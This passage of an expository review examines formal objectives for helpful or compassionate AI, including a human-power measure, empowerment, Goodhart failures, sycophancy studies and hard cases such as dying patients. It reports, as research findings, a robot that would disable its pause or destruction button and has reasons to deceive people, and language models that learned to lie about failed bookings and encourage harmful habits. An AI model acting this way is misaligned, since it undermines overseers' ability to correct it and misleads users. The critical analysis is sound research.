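Every moment adds a negative amount to the sum, so two moments that each have an aggregate of 2 score lower than one such moment. The robot could therefore gain by ending the process early. A designer can prevent this by giving all possible futures the same length, for example by letting the final state repeat.

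The fifth formula turns scores into actions:

probability of an action ∝ 2^(β × Q)

Q is the long-term score expected after the action, with bad results given extra weight in the average. This is the same noisily rational rule, now applied to the robot. At β = 5, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot always to choose the highest-scoring action, because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximization might drive those aspects to undesirable values.

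This protection makes the robot less likely to take the best action when there are many poor ones. If one action is best and a hundred others are each one bit worse, the robot takes the best one only 24% of the time at β = 5.

| Parameter | What a higher value does | What the axioms permit | Value in the 2025 simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ζ | Favours reliable goals | Above 1 | 2 |
| ξ | Protects the least powerful | Above 0 | 1 |
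| η | Keeps power steady over time | Either sign, or a plain sum | 1.1 |
| ρ | Reduces uncertainty | Either sign, or a plain average | 1 |
| β | Makes the robot choose high scores more consistently | Not derived from axioms | 5 |

### Behaviour proved in small models

None of the formulas has a term for obedience or promises. Heitzig and Potham argue that such behaviour would follow from pursuing the long-term score, and they prove parts of this in small models with one person.

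One result concerns how many options to offer. If each option meets a different goal and the person is noisily rational with consistency β(person), the best number is about

(e^β(person) − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, the robot should offer the woman about six dishes if her β is 2, and she then gets the one she wants about 60% of the time. If she is tired and her β is 1, it should offer only two. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would keep adding dishes.

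The robot also has a reason to check an order before carrying it out. Suppose the person giving orders chooses the wrong command 10% of the time and discounts each step by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, her capability to get what she wants is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, this rises to 0.96, and a second request lowers it slightly. The robot must eventually obey, because otherwise she could never attain the goal. The 2025 version gave two as the best number of requests at this error rate, but the later proof corrects this to one.

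Heitzig and Potham's second reason for checking is that an irreversible action ends her chance to change her mind. This is their main argument that the robot would be reluctant to cause irreversible change. However, the proof assumes that the robot cares only about her present power, so it covers mistaken commands but not the value of keeping a decision open.

The robot's commitments help her because she can plan around them. If one button makes tea and another makes soup, but neither is labelled, she has a 50% chance of getting the one she wants, and her power is −1 bit under the same simplification as before. If the buttons are labelled and the robot has promised to honour the labels, her power is 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that committing in advance to its best policy never lowers the robot's score and usually raises it. The proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational and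 that the robot maximizes fully, but the fifth formula is meant to avoid full maximization.

The result on accepting correction is less reassuring. A pause button gives the woman one extra bit of power, since she can choose whether the robot runs, but pausing it removes its help. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot would usually leave the pause button working but disable a button that destroys the robot, because destruction would end its help permanently. The robot might also disable the pause button if she was likely to press it or depended heavily on the robot.

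Suppose the robot's help is worth *d* bits to her, ξ and η are 1, and there is little discounting. The formulas then imply that the robot leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she pauses it at any given moment is below about 1/(2^*d* − 1). This limit is 14% if the robot's help is worth 3 bits, and 0.1% if it is worth 10. The published proof makes the robot look more tolerant because it raises *d* to a power instead of raising 2 to the power *d*, as the formulas do.

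Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot would resist a pause only when this increases human power, so the resistance may not be undesirable. But the robot relies on its own estimate of how much it helps. A robot that overestimates its usefulness would be the most likely to disable the button, and people would have a particularly good reason to pause it. Their other suggestion is more useful. The designer could make the robot plan for some chance that it will break down or start working against people, which would give it a reason not to let them become too dependent on it.

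### One simulation and several conjectures

In the only simulation, which is small, Heitzig and Potham put a robot and one simulated person in a grid with a locked door between the person and their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. So the objective can produce a useful sequence of steps without the robot guessing the goal. With only one person, the experiment couldn't test how the robot shares power among people. It also had no bystander like those in Yang and colleagues' grids.

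Heitzig and Potham expect a robot with this objective to follow social norms that help most people get what they want, but this is still a conjecture. If people in a corridor assume that everyone keeps to the right, a robot that keeps to the left gets in their way and makes their goals harder to attain. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to follow such norms, because its score doesn't depend on what people expect of one another.

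Because the objective takes people's expectations into account, it also gives the robot a reason to deceive them. Suppose two neighbours would each clean a shared hallway only if they thought the other would. The robot could falsely tell each that the other had promised to do so, and both would be better able to attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about one another and what the robot's model predicts.

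They also expect that the robot might gain more power than the people it helps. Even if it shares all its research findings, some may be useful only to the robot because no person can understand them.

### Who writes the list of goals

Individual power depends on how finely someone divides the possible goals. A panel that can set the kitchen lights to any of 256 colours adds almost nothing if the list of goals contains only meals and "the lights are on". If each colour is a separate goal, the panel adds 8 bits, more than a panel that can make any of four dishes.

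Heitzig and Potham recognize that a list of goals can distort the measure or invite manipulation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* offers the alternative of treating every possible state as a goal. This avoids the need for a list, but every colour of the lights counts again, so the measure loses much of its advantage over channel capacity. Another suggestion is to derive the goals from what language models have learned about people in general. This wouldn't require data about any individual, but someone would still have to decide when two descriptions count as one goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, warn that a robot maximizing people's power could manipulate the choice of goals.

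The robot can also make mistakes if its model of human behaviour is wrong. If it assumes the tired woman's β is 3, it offers her 19 dishes and concludes that she has gained power. Her true β is 1, so she gets the dish she wants 13% of the time, compared with 73% if the robot had offered two.

The 2025 version makes one deliberately inaccurate assumption, that people expect the robot to do the worst thing its promises allow. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage the robot to make promises, not because it is realistic. If a person trusts the robot more than that, the robot's estimate of what she can attain will be wrong. Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce other "convenient" but inaccurate models, and call for independent experts to attack the whole approach.

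### The power to do harm

Because all goals count equally, being able to poison a neighbour adds as much to someone's power as being able to make tea. Heitzig and Potham reply that if a person will probably use something to hurt themselves or someone else, the victim's later loss of power counts against the robot providing it. Harm to others should count especially heavily if it leaves the victim with much less power than everyone else.

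This answer relies on the robot's prediction of who is dangerous, but the robot doesn't infer people's actual goals. The 2025 version treats each person's goal as an independent random draw from the list. So in the model, a threat someone made yesterday doesn't make that person more likely to have a violent goal today, unless the designer adds that connection in some other way.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot starts with equal weight on every goal and changes the weights as it learns about a person. If it learned quickly, it would behave more like an assistant that infers goals, and if it learned slowly, it would mostly preserve options. This compromise would let the robot take a threat seriously, but it would also bring back the risk of being confidently wrong about what someone wants.

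### Calculating it for more than a few rooms

The robot can calculate the scores exactly only in small worlds, by working backwards from every possible ending. For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot first learn how people would pursue each goal, then learn its own policy together with the power that this policy gives people.

Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to work reliably but are less certain about the second. What the robot should do depends on what people can attain, which in turn depends on what the robot does, so the estimates may never settle. One advantage of the method is that its formulas contain sums and averages that a program can estimate from samples. At ρ = 1, the program can also update the long-term score one step at a time. Larger algorithms and tests with real people are left to later work.

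## How these objectives fail when pursued too hard

Like Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, the other formulas leave things out. Each replaces what is good for others with a quantity that an agent can calculate, and an agent that pursues this quantity hard enough may stop helping them.

| Approach | What stands for the other's good | How the agent or researcher measures it | Who counts | How heavily |
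|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted payoffs | Money, or relief from noise | The experimenter sets the amounts | One other person | A weight fitted to choices |
| Nested altruism | Total happiness | Assumed known, or asked about | Everyone a person cares about, directly or through others | One weight per relationship |
| Social rewards | Points the others collect | Read from the game, or estimated from the agent's own rewards | The other players | A weight, inequality penalties or a target ratio |
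| Active inference | Expected free energy, or bodily need | The agent's model of its partner | One partner | A tied weight λ, or a fixed coupling |
| Helping and hindering | Reward the other can expect | An observer's inference from behaviour | One other agent | ρ, which is negative for hinderers |
| Goal inference | Reaching the person's goal | Inference from actions and words | The user | It is the whole objective |
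| Empowerment | Options, or influence on the future | Bits, or an estimate of them | The user | The whole objective, or a small bonus |
| Joint empowerment | The same | The same | The user and a bystander | Equally |
| Shared power | Ability to attain any possible goal | A model of how people would act | Everyone on a fixed list | More for people with less power |

### When more of the proxy does harm

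Suppose the robot has ten units of effort to divide between giving the woman more options, *x*, and making time for companionship, *y*. The true value of her evening is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The designer can measure only *x*.

| Options | Companionship | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

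Between 1 and 5 the proxy and the true value rise together, so a designer who tests the robot in that range will conclude that the proxy works. Beyond 5, each extra option takes away more value through lost companionship than it adds. At 9 the true value for her is back to its starting level. The last unit lowers it by 0.84, nearly twice what she gained between 1 and 5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the robot's objective contains only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. (The freedom of the bystander whom an assistant learned to freeze was a missing attribute of this kind.)

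That need not be a disaster if the lowest value is tolerable. In the example, companionship can't fall below zero, which limits the loss. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing, but measure only two. Whichever two they choose, the total value rises at first and later falls below its starting point.

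A proxy can also become useless without becoming harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that which outcome occurs depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Harm is more likely when very large errors are not especially rare, because a robot searching for the highest score will then tend to find them.

Options are also a risky proxy because people mostly want them as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a means even slightly can make an agent hold on to the means and never reach the end. Say a dinner out is worth 100 points to the woman and takes 50 evenings of saving. The designer adds 5 points for each evening she has the money in hand. Going out whenever she can afford it averages about 2 points an evening, while keeping the money forever averages 5. The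 robot therefore advises her never to go, even though each bonus is only a twentieth of the dinner's value.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal, and all four occur among the nine approaches.

Regressional failure comes from noise. The highest measurements are usually high partly by luck, so a designer who selects for them also selects for luck. Suppose a designer copies the weight that the most generous man in the Caltech experiment placed on others. If half the variance in the fitted weights is noise, a man who measures 0.4 above average is probably only about 0.2 above it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest kind of failure to overcome, because the designer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score.

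In extremal failure, optimization pushes the world outside the range where the proxy worked. A small reward for the spread of possible end states led a copilot to help people land a spacecraft, but a large one made it hover. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate because the behaviour can change sharply and without warning.

Causal failure happens when an agent changes the proxy without advancing the goal. A gap between two agents' rewards often means that one has too little, but the agent that destroyed its neighbour's apples closed the gap without feeding anyone.

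Adversarial failure requires a second agent with goals of its own. People take visible help as a sign of care. Chandra and colleagues' program used that inference to make a robot look helpful until it trapped the cheese.

### Changing the person to fit the objective

When an objective concerns a person rather than an object such as an apple or a spacecraft, an agent can also raise its score by changing what the person wants, how she behaves or what she seems to need.

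Suppose the robot's soufflés succeed half the time and are worth 10 to the woman when they do, so a soufflé evening is worth 5 on average. Toast never fails but is worth only 4. The robot could spend one evening praising toast. That evening would be worth nothing to her, but afterward she would value toast at 8.

| Evenings the robot plans for | Soufflés every evening | Persuasion, then toast |
|---|---|---|
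| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 72 |

A robot that looks three or more evenings ahead will persuade her. By her original tastes, those ten evenings are worth only 36.

Different objectives reward different changes in the person being helped. A robot that minimizes a person's surprise scores better if she eats the same dinner at the same time every night. One that maximizes her effective empowerment could instead raise its score by making her less sure that she wants her usual tea. An agent that responds to signs of distress can teach her to stop showing them.

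Measuring the difference a helper makes, as Wu and colleagues do, can reward dependence. Suppose a woman would get dinner ready on time on 95 evenings out of 100 without her robot's help. The robot can then make a difference on at most five. After a year of the robot cooking, she might manage only 40 alone. The robot can now make a difference on up to 60 evenings, but some of that apparent benefit comes from skills she has forgotten.

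In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues model this problem with a reward function that depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change that state, so "maximize her reward" is ambiguous until someone decides which version of her should judge each outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide and find that each either lets the machine influence her in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious.

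Letting her judge each evening by her tastes at the time leads to the persuasion in the table. Using only her final tastes gives the robot even more freedom, because her earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of language models on people's ratings resembles this second rule, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

Judging everything by her original tastes would protect her from the toast, but it would also hold her to those tastes if she later had good reason to change them. It wouldn't rule out influence, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

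Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. A robot that plans for only one or two evenings doesn't change the woman's tastes. However, a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets attention now but loses the user's trust later. A recommender that plans further ahead may avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no machine. The toast plan fails this test because her original self prefers the soufflés. Many plans that people welcome would fail too, and sometimes the only behaviour that passes is doing nothing. We can't identify the welcome plans from the numbers alone, because the same table could describe a robot that spends an unpleasant evening getting her to enjoy exercise.

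### Language models trained on approval

Developers can train a language model on users' ratings, making it more likely to give replies like those that earned a thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this with a small model and simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In one setting, a flight booking failed, but the user couldn't see that. Users who heard about the error tended to give poor ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

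In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which raised its score because many more users went ahead.

In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful habits even when only 2% of users rewarded this. It identified those users from their background information and gave the others proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference. When asked to write out its reasoning, such a model almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

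Two countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing in safety data barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having a second model filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about flights, but the first model then learned to talk users out of booking. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't measure how often real people reward it.

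### Flattery and lost judgment among real users

Real users sometimes prefer the less reliable assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model different instructions and tested whether it kept to correct answers when a user disputed them. Its accuracy was 82% when told to put accuracy before agreement, 60% with no special instructions, and 9% when told to flatter. In studies with about 400 people, users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the versions told to flatter scored no better than the one with no special instructions, and users' final writing was about equally good with all of them.

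Ratings from deployed assistants show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to let the assistant make their moral judgments or decisions for them. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average for these conversations. It was well below average when users had acted on the advice and regretted it, but still high when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

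The same study tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies didn't much change how often replies were disempowering, so this preference model neither caused the problem nor corrected it.

Flattery may also affect people's companionship, which the robot in the square-root example failed to measure. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal matters with an assistant every other day for three weeks. Those with a flattering assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real social contact afterward than those with a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate test, 54.6% of participants chose the flattering assistant over a neutral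 and a challenging one, mainly because it made them feel understood. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that a flattering assistant made people less willing to repair a conflict, although they trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against general alarm about sycophancy. In the study, 1,500 people made economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the choice a person was leaning towards than against it. Even so, people with opposing leanings ended up closer together if they used the chatbot than if they didn't. Of 249 experts, 82% had predicted the reverse. A more flattering version weakened this effect but didn't reverse it, and people found that version less useful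 and less enjoyable.

These findings are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann explain their result by saying that someone deciding how to invest can discount the flattery and still use the facts. But if someone wants to feel understood, the flattery itself provides that. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared their chatbot with no chatbot, while Ibrahim and colleagues mainly compared theirs with a neutral one.

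There is less evidence about whether people lose the ability to manage alone. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on chatbots said their abilities were fading and they had lost confidence. One said "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot". These are self-reports, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers it an open question whether the loss of skill lasts. Losing a skill is also not always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

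*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software students who had stopped judging what an AI was doing in their projects. Looser deadlines and some teaching on how to work with AI helped some of them start again.

### What the remedies prevent and what they cost

The square-root example gives a rough comparison of the remedies. The robot starts with one unit of options and nine of companionship, and without a remedy it ends up with ten units of options and no companionship.

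| Remedy | Options at the end | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3.16 |
| Robot thinks companionship is 50% likely to matter | 8 | 4.24 |
| Robot thinks it is 10% likely to matter | 9.9 | 3.46 |
| Soft maximization, β = 1 | Varies | 3.51 on average |
| Soft maximization, β = 0.2 | Varies | 4.01 on average |
| Robot must leave companionship as it is | 1 | 4.00 |
| Score of options + 0.9 × companionship | 10 | 3.16 |
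| Score of log(options) + log(companionship) | 5 | 4.47 |
| Woman reviews the objective after every unit | 5 | 4.47 |

Uncertainty about the objective keeps a robot from sacrificing everything that its best guess leaves out, but it also makes the robot hesitate and ask more questions. It protects only the goods that the robot thinks a person might value. If the robot assigns zero probability to her valuing companionship, it will still sacrifice companionship. Uncertainty also does little to stop the robot from changing what she wants. If the robot persuades her to want toast, her request for toast is accurate evidence of her new preference.

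Soft maximization, in which the robot only tends to choose higher-scoring options, makes the extreme outcome less likely. It gives up some benefit whenever the proxy is right, and it can also pick a bad option at random. It is particularly weak against permanent changes. A robot with a 10% chance of trying to persuade her on any given evening has an 88% chance of trying at least once in 20 evenings.

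Limits on influence can rule such changes out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot leaves every unmeasured attribute as it was, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the example, though, every new option uses effort that was going to companionship, so the robot can do nothing. Making a robot protect attributes that nobody has listed is also hard. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar limit on changing preferences, under which her tastes must develop as they would have without the robot. This would stop the robot from persuading her to want toast, but also from helping her to like exercise.

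Combining objectives helps only if the designer does it carefully. Adding companionship to the score at 0.9 times the weight of options doesn't change the robot's behavior, because it still gains 0.1 from every unit it shifts from companionship to options. The logarithms work because they make each unit of a good worth more as the good becomes scarce, like the formulas that protect the poorest player or the least powerful person. But each added part needs its own measure, which the robot can also game. If the designer measures companionship by asking the woman whether she feels understood, the robot can raise its score by flattering her.

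Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for the person to update the objective as the world changes. They show that this can guarantee improvement for a while if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for the person to react. If the woman first checks after eight units, the robot has already reached nine and she has gained nothing. In their model, combining regular updates with a limit on side effects can lead to the best possible outcome.

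Updating also depends on the woman's judgment, which the robot may have changed. She could keep approving its objective because the robot flatters her, or because she has stopped thinking about the objective. A questionnaire might not reveal this. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, fixed-choice survey questions did not detect that students had given up their judgment. The researchers learned of it only when students described the experience in their own words.

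## Whether any of these objectives amounts to compassion

Psychologists have found compassion hard to define even in people. Strauss, Lever Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *What is Compassion and How Can We Measure it?*, combined earlier definitions into five elements: recognizing suffering, understanding that everyone suffers, feeling for the person, tolerating the uncomfortable feelings this causes, and acting or wanting to act to relieve the suffering. They take the Buddhist view mainly from the Dalai Lama, who defines compassion as openness to others' suffering "with a commitment to relieve it". Buddhists also see it as a response based on reason, with the selfless aim of freeing others from suffering.

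These definitions suggest four conditions for an objective to count as compassion. One is that it responds to suffering in particular. Strauss and colleagues distinguish compassion from empathy partly because people can also empathize with joy. A plain sum of payoffs treats relief from suffering like any other gain. If a robot can raise one person from 2 to 7 or another from 20 to 26, maximizing the sum means helping the person who was already doing well. Xu and colleagues' logarithms favour the worse-off person, but they are undefined at zero and below, where a designer might well place someone in agony. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents come closer, because they respond to a partner's unmet need.

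Compassion also has to be for the other person's sake. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, separates feeling happier because others are happy from being willing to help them even when it makes one less happy. In Ng's thought experiment, the Devil gives someone two seconds to choose between two buttons. The first sends the chooser to a paradise worth 1,000 trillion units of happiness and everyone else to hell, at minus 1,000 trillion each. The second gives the chooser 999 trillion and everyone else 100 trillion each. The chooser then forgets this world, and so feels no guilt or pride afterwards. Ng expects most people to press the second button, which they can't be doing for their own happiness. However, this choice requires very little concern for others. With eight billion other people, any weight *w* above about one nine-trillionth is enough.

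A positive weight on another's payoff meets this condition because the agent values the other's gain directly. Neither a penalty for having less than others nor gift-giving between selfish agents meets it.

The third condition is that concern extends beyond one client. Strauss and colleagues cite several researchers who hold that people can feel compassion for strangers they will never meet. Concern for strangers could make a robot hard to sell. In an example from BBC Science Focus's *How to make AI that works, for us*, Harriet comes home hungry after missing lunch, and her robot tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia are in greater need. But compassion doesn't require weighing everyone's needs equally. A nurse can care about everyone and still go home when her shift ends, and a robot could give Harriet priority as long as it didn't ignore a neighbour who collapsed on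 the stairs.

Finally, compassion can conflict with what the other person asks for, because granting a request may not relieve the suffering behind it and may cause more. The remaining elements in Strauss and colleagues' definition include feelings, and testing an objective cannot settle whether a machine is conscious and could have them.

### A dying patient in pain

Suppose a woman has a few days to live and can't leave her bed. She can ask for the window open or shut, and for music or quiet, so she can bring about four states of the room. The last column of the table uses Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, with five possible goals for her: each of those four states, and being comfortable.

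| Care | Pain out of 10 | Empowerment in bits | Power over five goals in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Painkiller, still awake | 1 | 2 | 2.32 |
| Deep sedation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The painkiller doesn't change her empowerment. If the pain had kept her from speaking, relief would raise the score, but only because she could then ask for the window. Sedation counts as a loss on both measures. An assistant that adds up her empowerment over time would also prefer a longer, more painful death to a shorter, more comfortable one, as long as she stayed awake.

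Heitzig and Potham's measure counts comfort, but only as one goal among many. If a person in pain could still attain 1,000 other goals, relieving her pain would add about 0.001 bits to the measure.

An objective based on the patient's pain works in this case, but it would fail for some other patients. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi expects most terminally ill patients to want painkillers. He also recounts that Sigmund Freud refused strong ones because he would rather "think in torment" than be unable to think clearly. A robot that minimized pain would have sedated Freud. One that maximized empowerment would have let him think, but it would also have kept the other patients awake, including those who wanted painkillers.

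Goal inference can work for both patients if the assistant takes into account what they say, since neither can reveal much about their goals through actions. It works less well for a patient who isn't fine but says she is because her daughter is in the room.

### A goal that is ruining someone

Ng retells a 1997 newspaper report about a man in Tianjin who earned about 600 yuan a month and wanted a mobile phone that cost more than 9,000. He ate too little for over four months, borrowed 2,000 from relatives and bought the phone. He then fainted while cycling between friends' houses to show it off. An assistant that inferred his goal perfectly might have helped him skip meals to reach it, even though this harmed his wellbeing.

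An assistant that preserved the man's options would probably have objected, because hunger and debt left him able to do less. The same reasoning applies to drug addiction, which Harsanyi says greatly reduces people's control over their lives. But this assistant would also have objected if the man had spent his savings and health nursing a sick parent.

Harsanyi's own answer is to serve informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He describes an addict who has carefully decided to quit but can seldom resist the urge. If the man seems serious about quitting, for example because he seeks medical help, Harsanyi takes quitting to be his real preference.

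An assistant that learns from behaviour could easily reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether he wants the drug or wants to quit, and assumes that the option he prefers is worth 3 to him and the other is worth 1, with β = 1. If he takes the drug on nine evenings and refuses it on one, the odds that he wants it rise to almost nine million to one. If he then booked an appointment at a clinic, the assistant would still conclude that he wants the drug, unless it assumed that someone who wants to quit is millions of times more likely to book one than someone who wants the drug.

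A designer could tell the assistant to trust careful decisions over urges. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people's preferences can adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings without becoming better informed. Someone who has learned over twenty years to ask for nothing may still do so when they know all the facts.

An agent that responded to need would have fed the man in Tianjin, but it might also supply the addict, because withdrawal is real suffering. Whether it did would depend on how far ahead it looked.

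### Someone who enjoys another's misery

Suppose a thousand people would each get 0.01 units of pleasure from a video of a boy falling off a stage, and the boy would lose 8 units if they saw it. The total is +2, so a robot that maximizes total payoff would post the video.

This is an old problem for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total happiness they produce. *Scarre on Evil Pleasures* (2009) examines the philosopher Geoffrey Scarre's reply that sadistic pleasures undermine the self-respect that happiness requires, and finds it plausible that they undermine it only in part. If this effect halved each viewer's pleasure, the total would fall to −3 and the robot would leave the video alone, but with two thousand viewers the total would be +2 again.

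Harsanyi's more direct solution, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), was to exclude "all clearly antisocial preferences", including sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the calculation. He argued that utilitarian duties come from goodwill towards others, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly proposes that machines "zero out" such preferences, in slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019). If Romeo and Juliet each put a weight of −0.5 on the other's happiness, this would restore their totals to 10 and 2, the pleasure each gets from dinner.

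It is difficult to decide which preferences to exclude. According to Ng, Harsanyi elsewhere suggested excluding all preferences about other people, even kind ones, apparently to avoid counting anyone's welfare twice. Ng objects that a mother's grief for her child is real suffering, perhaps worse than starvation. If one of two people must die and only one has a loving family, most people would hope the one with the family survives. Ng would therefore count what people feel about others' fates, but not any further concern that doesn't affect their own happiness.

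By that rule, the viewers' amusement counts too, because they really feel it. A designer who wants to include the mother's grief but exclude the amusement has to judge which feelings deserve weight on some basis other than intensity. Envy and resentment are even harder to judge. In the apple game, an agent penalized for being behind fined whoever pulled ahead, and this protected the trees. A tenant's resentment may be the best evidence that her landlord is mistreating her.

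An objective that responds only to suffering mostly avoids rewarding cruelty, without needing a list of forbidden preferences. Nobody in the audience was suffering for lack of the video, so their amusement earns no credit. The objective would still give weight to a cruel person who is miserable when stopped. An objective that shares power fairly protects the boy less well, because he might be embarrassed and still have nearly all his options open. An assistant that served one of the viewers would find the video for that viewer.

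An objective can exclude a preference and still count the person who has it. Harsanyi excludes cruel people's hostile feelings but keeps the people themselves in the moral community. The Dalai Lama goes further and calls an enemy one of the most important teachers, because people can't practise tolerance without one. A compassionate robot would refuse to help a bully hurt others but would still treat his toothache.

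### An infant or an animal

Suppose a robot is looking after a crying baby who may be hungry, cold or ill, and who would cry 90% of the time in each case. By Bayes' rule, the crying doesn't change the robot's beliefs about which of these is the cause. Inverse planning can't identify the cause either, because the baby isn't choosing a means to an end. The robot can still tell that something is wrong, and it could offer milk, then a blanket, and infer her needs from how she responds.

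A robot can try to increase a baby's empowerment even if she has no plan, but more options aren't always good for her. Once she can crawl, opening the stair gate gives her more places to go. The robot would keep it shut only if it looked far enough ahead to count the options she would lose by falling. Heitzig and Potham's objective covers human power, so a dog in a hot car would matter only through its effect on what people could attain.

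People usually judge others' wellbeing by what Harsanyi calls "imaginative empathy", asking how they would feel in the other person's position, with that person's tastes and background. This assumes that people react in much the same way once one allows for the known differences between them, and Harsanyi says nobody can test that assumption directly. He warns against obvious mistakes, such as judging a fish lover's dinner by one's own dislike of fish. Babies and dogs differ more from the observer, and they can't explain what the observer got wrong.

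A robot whose objective gives weight to unmet needs gets this case right if it has reliable signs of those needs, such as the baby's temperature or the dog's panting. Someone still has to choose the signs, and the robot could overlook an animal that goes quiet when it is in pain.

### A weight on the right thing

None of the nine approaches handles all four people. One response is that compassionate behaviour still requires only a stable weight on others' welfare, and that designers have put that weight on the wrong things, such as options, requests or points.

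Albarracin and colleagues' model is the clearest example of concern represented as a weight, though they don't claim that a weight is enough for compassion. They say the weight, λ, captures the motivation in empathic concern without modelling shared feeling or emotional contagion. They call it a placeholder because the designer sets it and it doesn't arise from the agent's own needs. They think genuine concern may require something like social urges that an agent can satisfy only when its partners do well.

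The absence of shared feeling may even be useful. Strauss and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Gilbert's argument that people overwhelmed by someone's distress may want to get away from it. A machine that didn't feel such distress would not have this reason to withdraw. But people notice suffering partly because it affects them, so the machine would need another way to notice it.

It is less clear that the weight should be stable. Albarracin and colleagues want λ to fall when a partner exploits the agent. This would protect the agent but also end its concern for anyone who gives nothing back. In their game, the agent has to choose between protecting itself and caring about its partner because it can express concern only by cooperating. Outside the game, someone can lock the door against an addicted thief and still hope that he gets treatment. An agent could do the same by keeping the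 weight constant and changing what it is willing to do.

The larger problem is defining welfare. An objective that gives weight to others' welfare would treat Freud and the woman in the next bed correctly only if its designer had already worked out what was good for each of them.

### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines shouldn't aim at preferences, because preferences come from people's values and reasons. The standard theory of rational choice describes how an agent can satisfy its preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a machine. A high rate of satisfied preferences therefore can't show whether the machine respected its users or changed what they wanted.

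Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine should follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people affected. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what someone values, helps them make an informed choice, and lets their values change without manipulating them. It might try to dissuade a person who wants to hurt someone out of anger, and refuse a direct request to do harm. These standards would address the case of the cruel user and allow questions about the phone.

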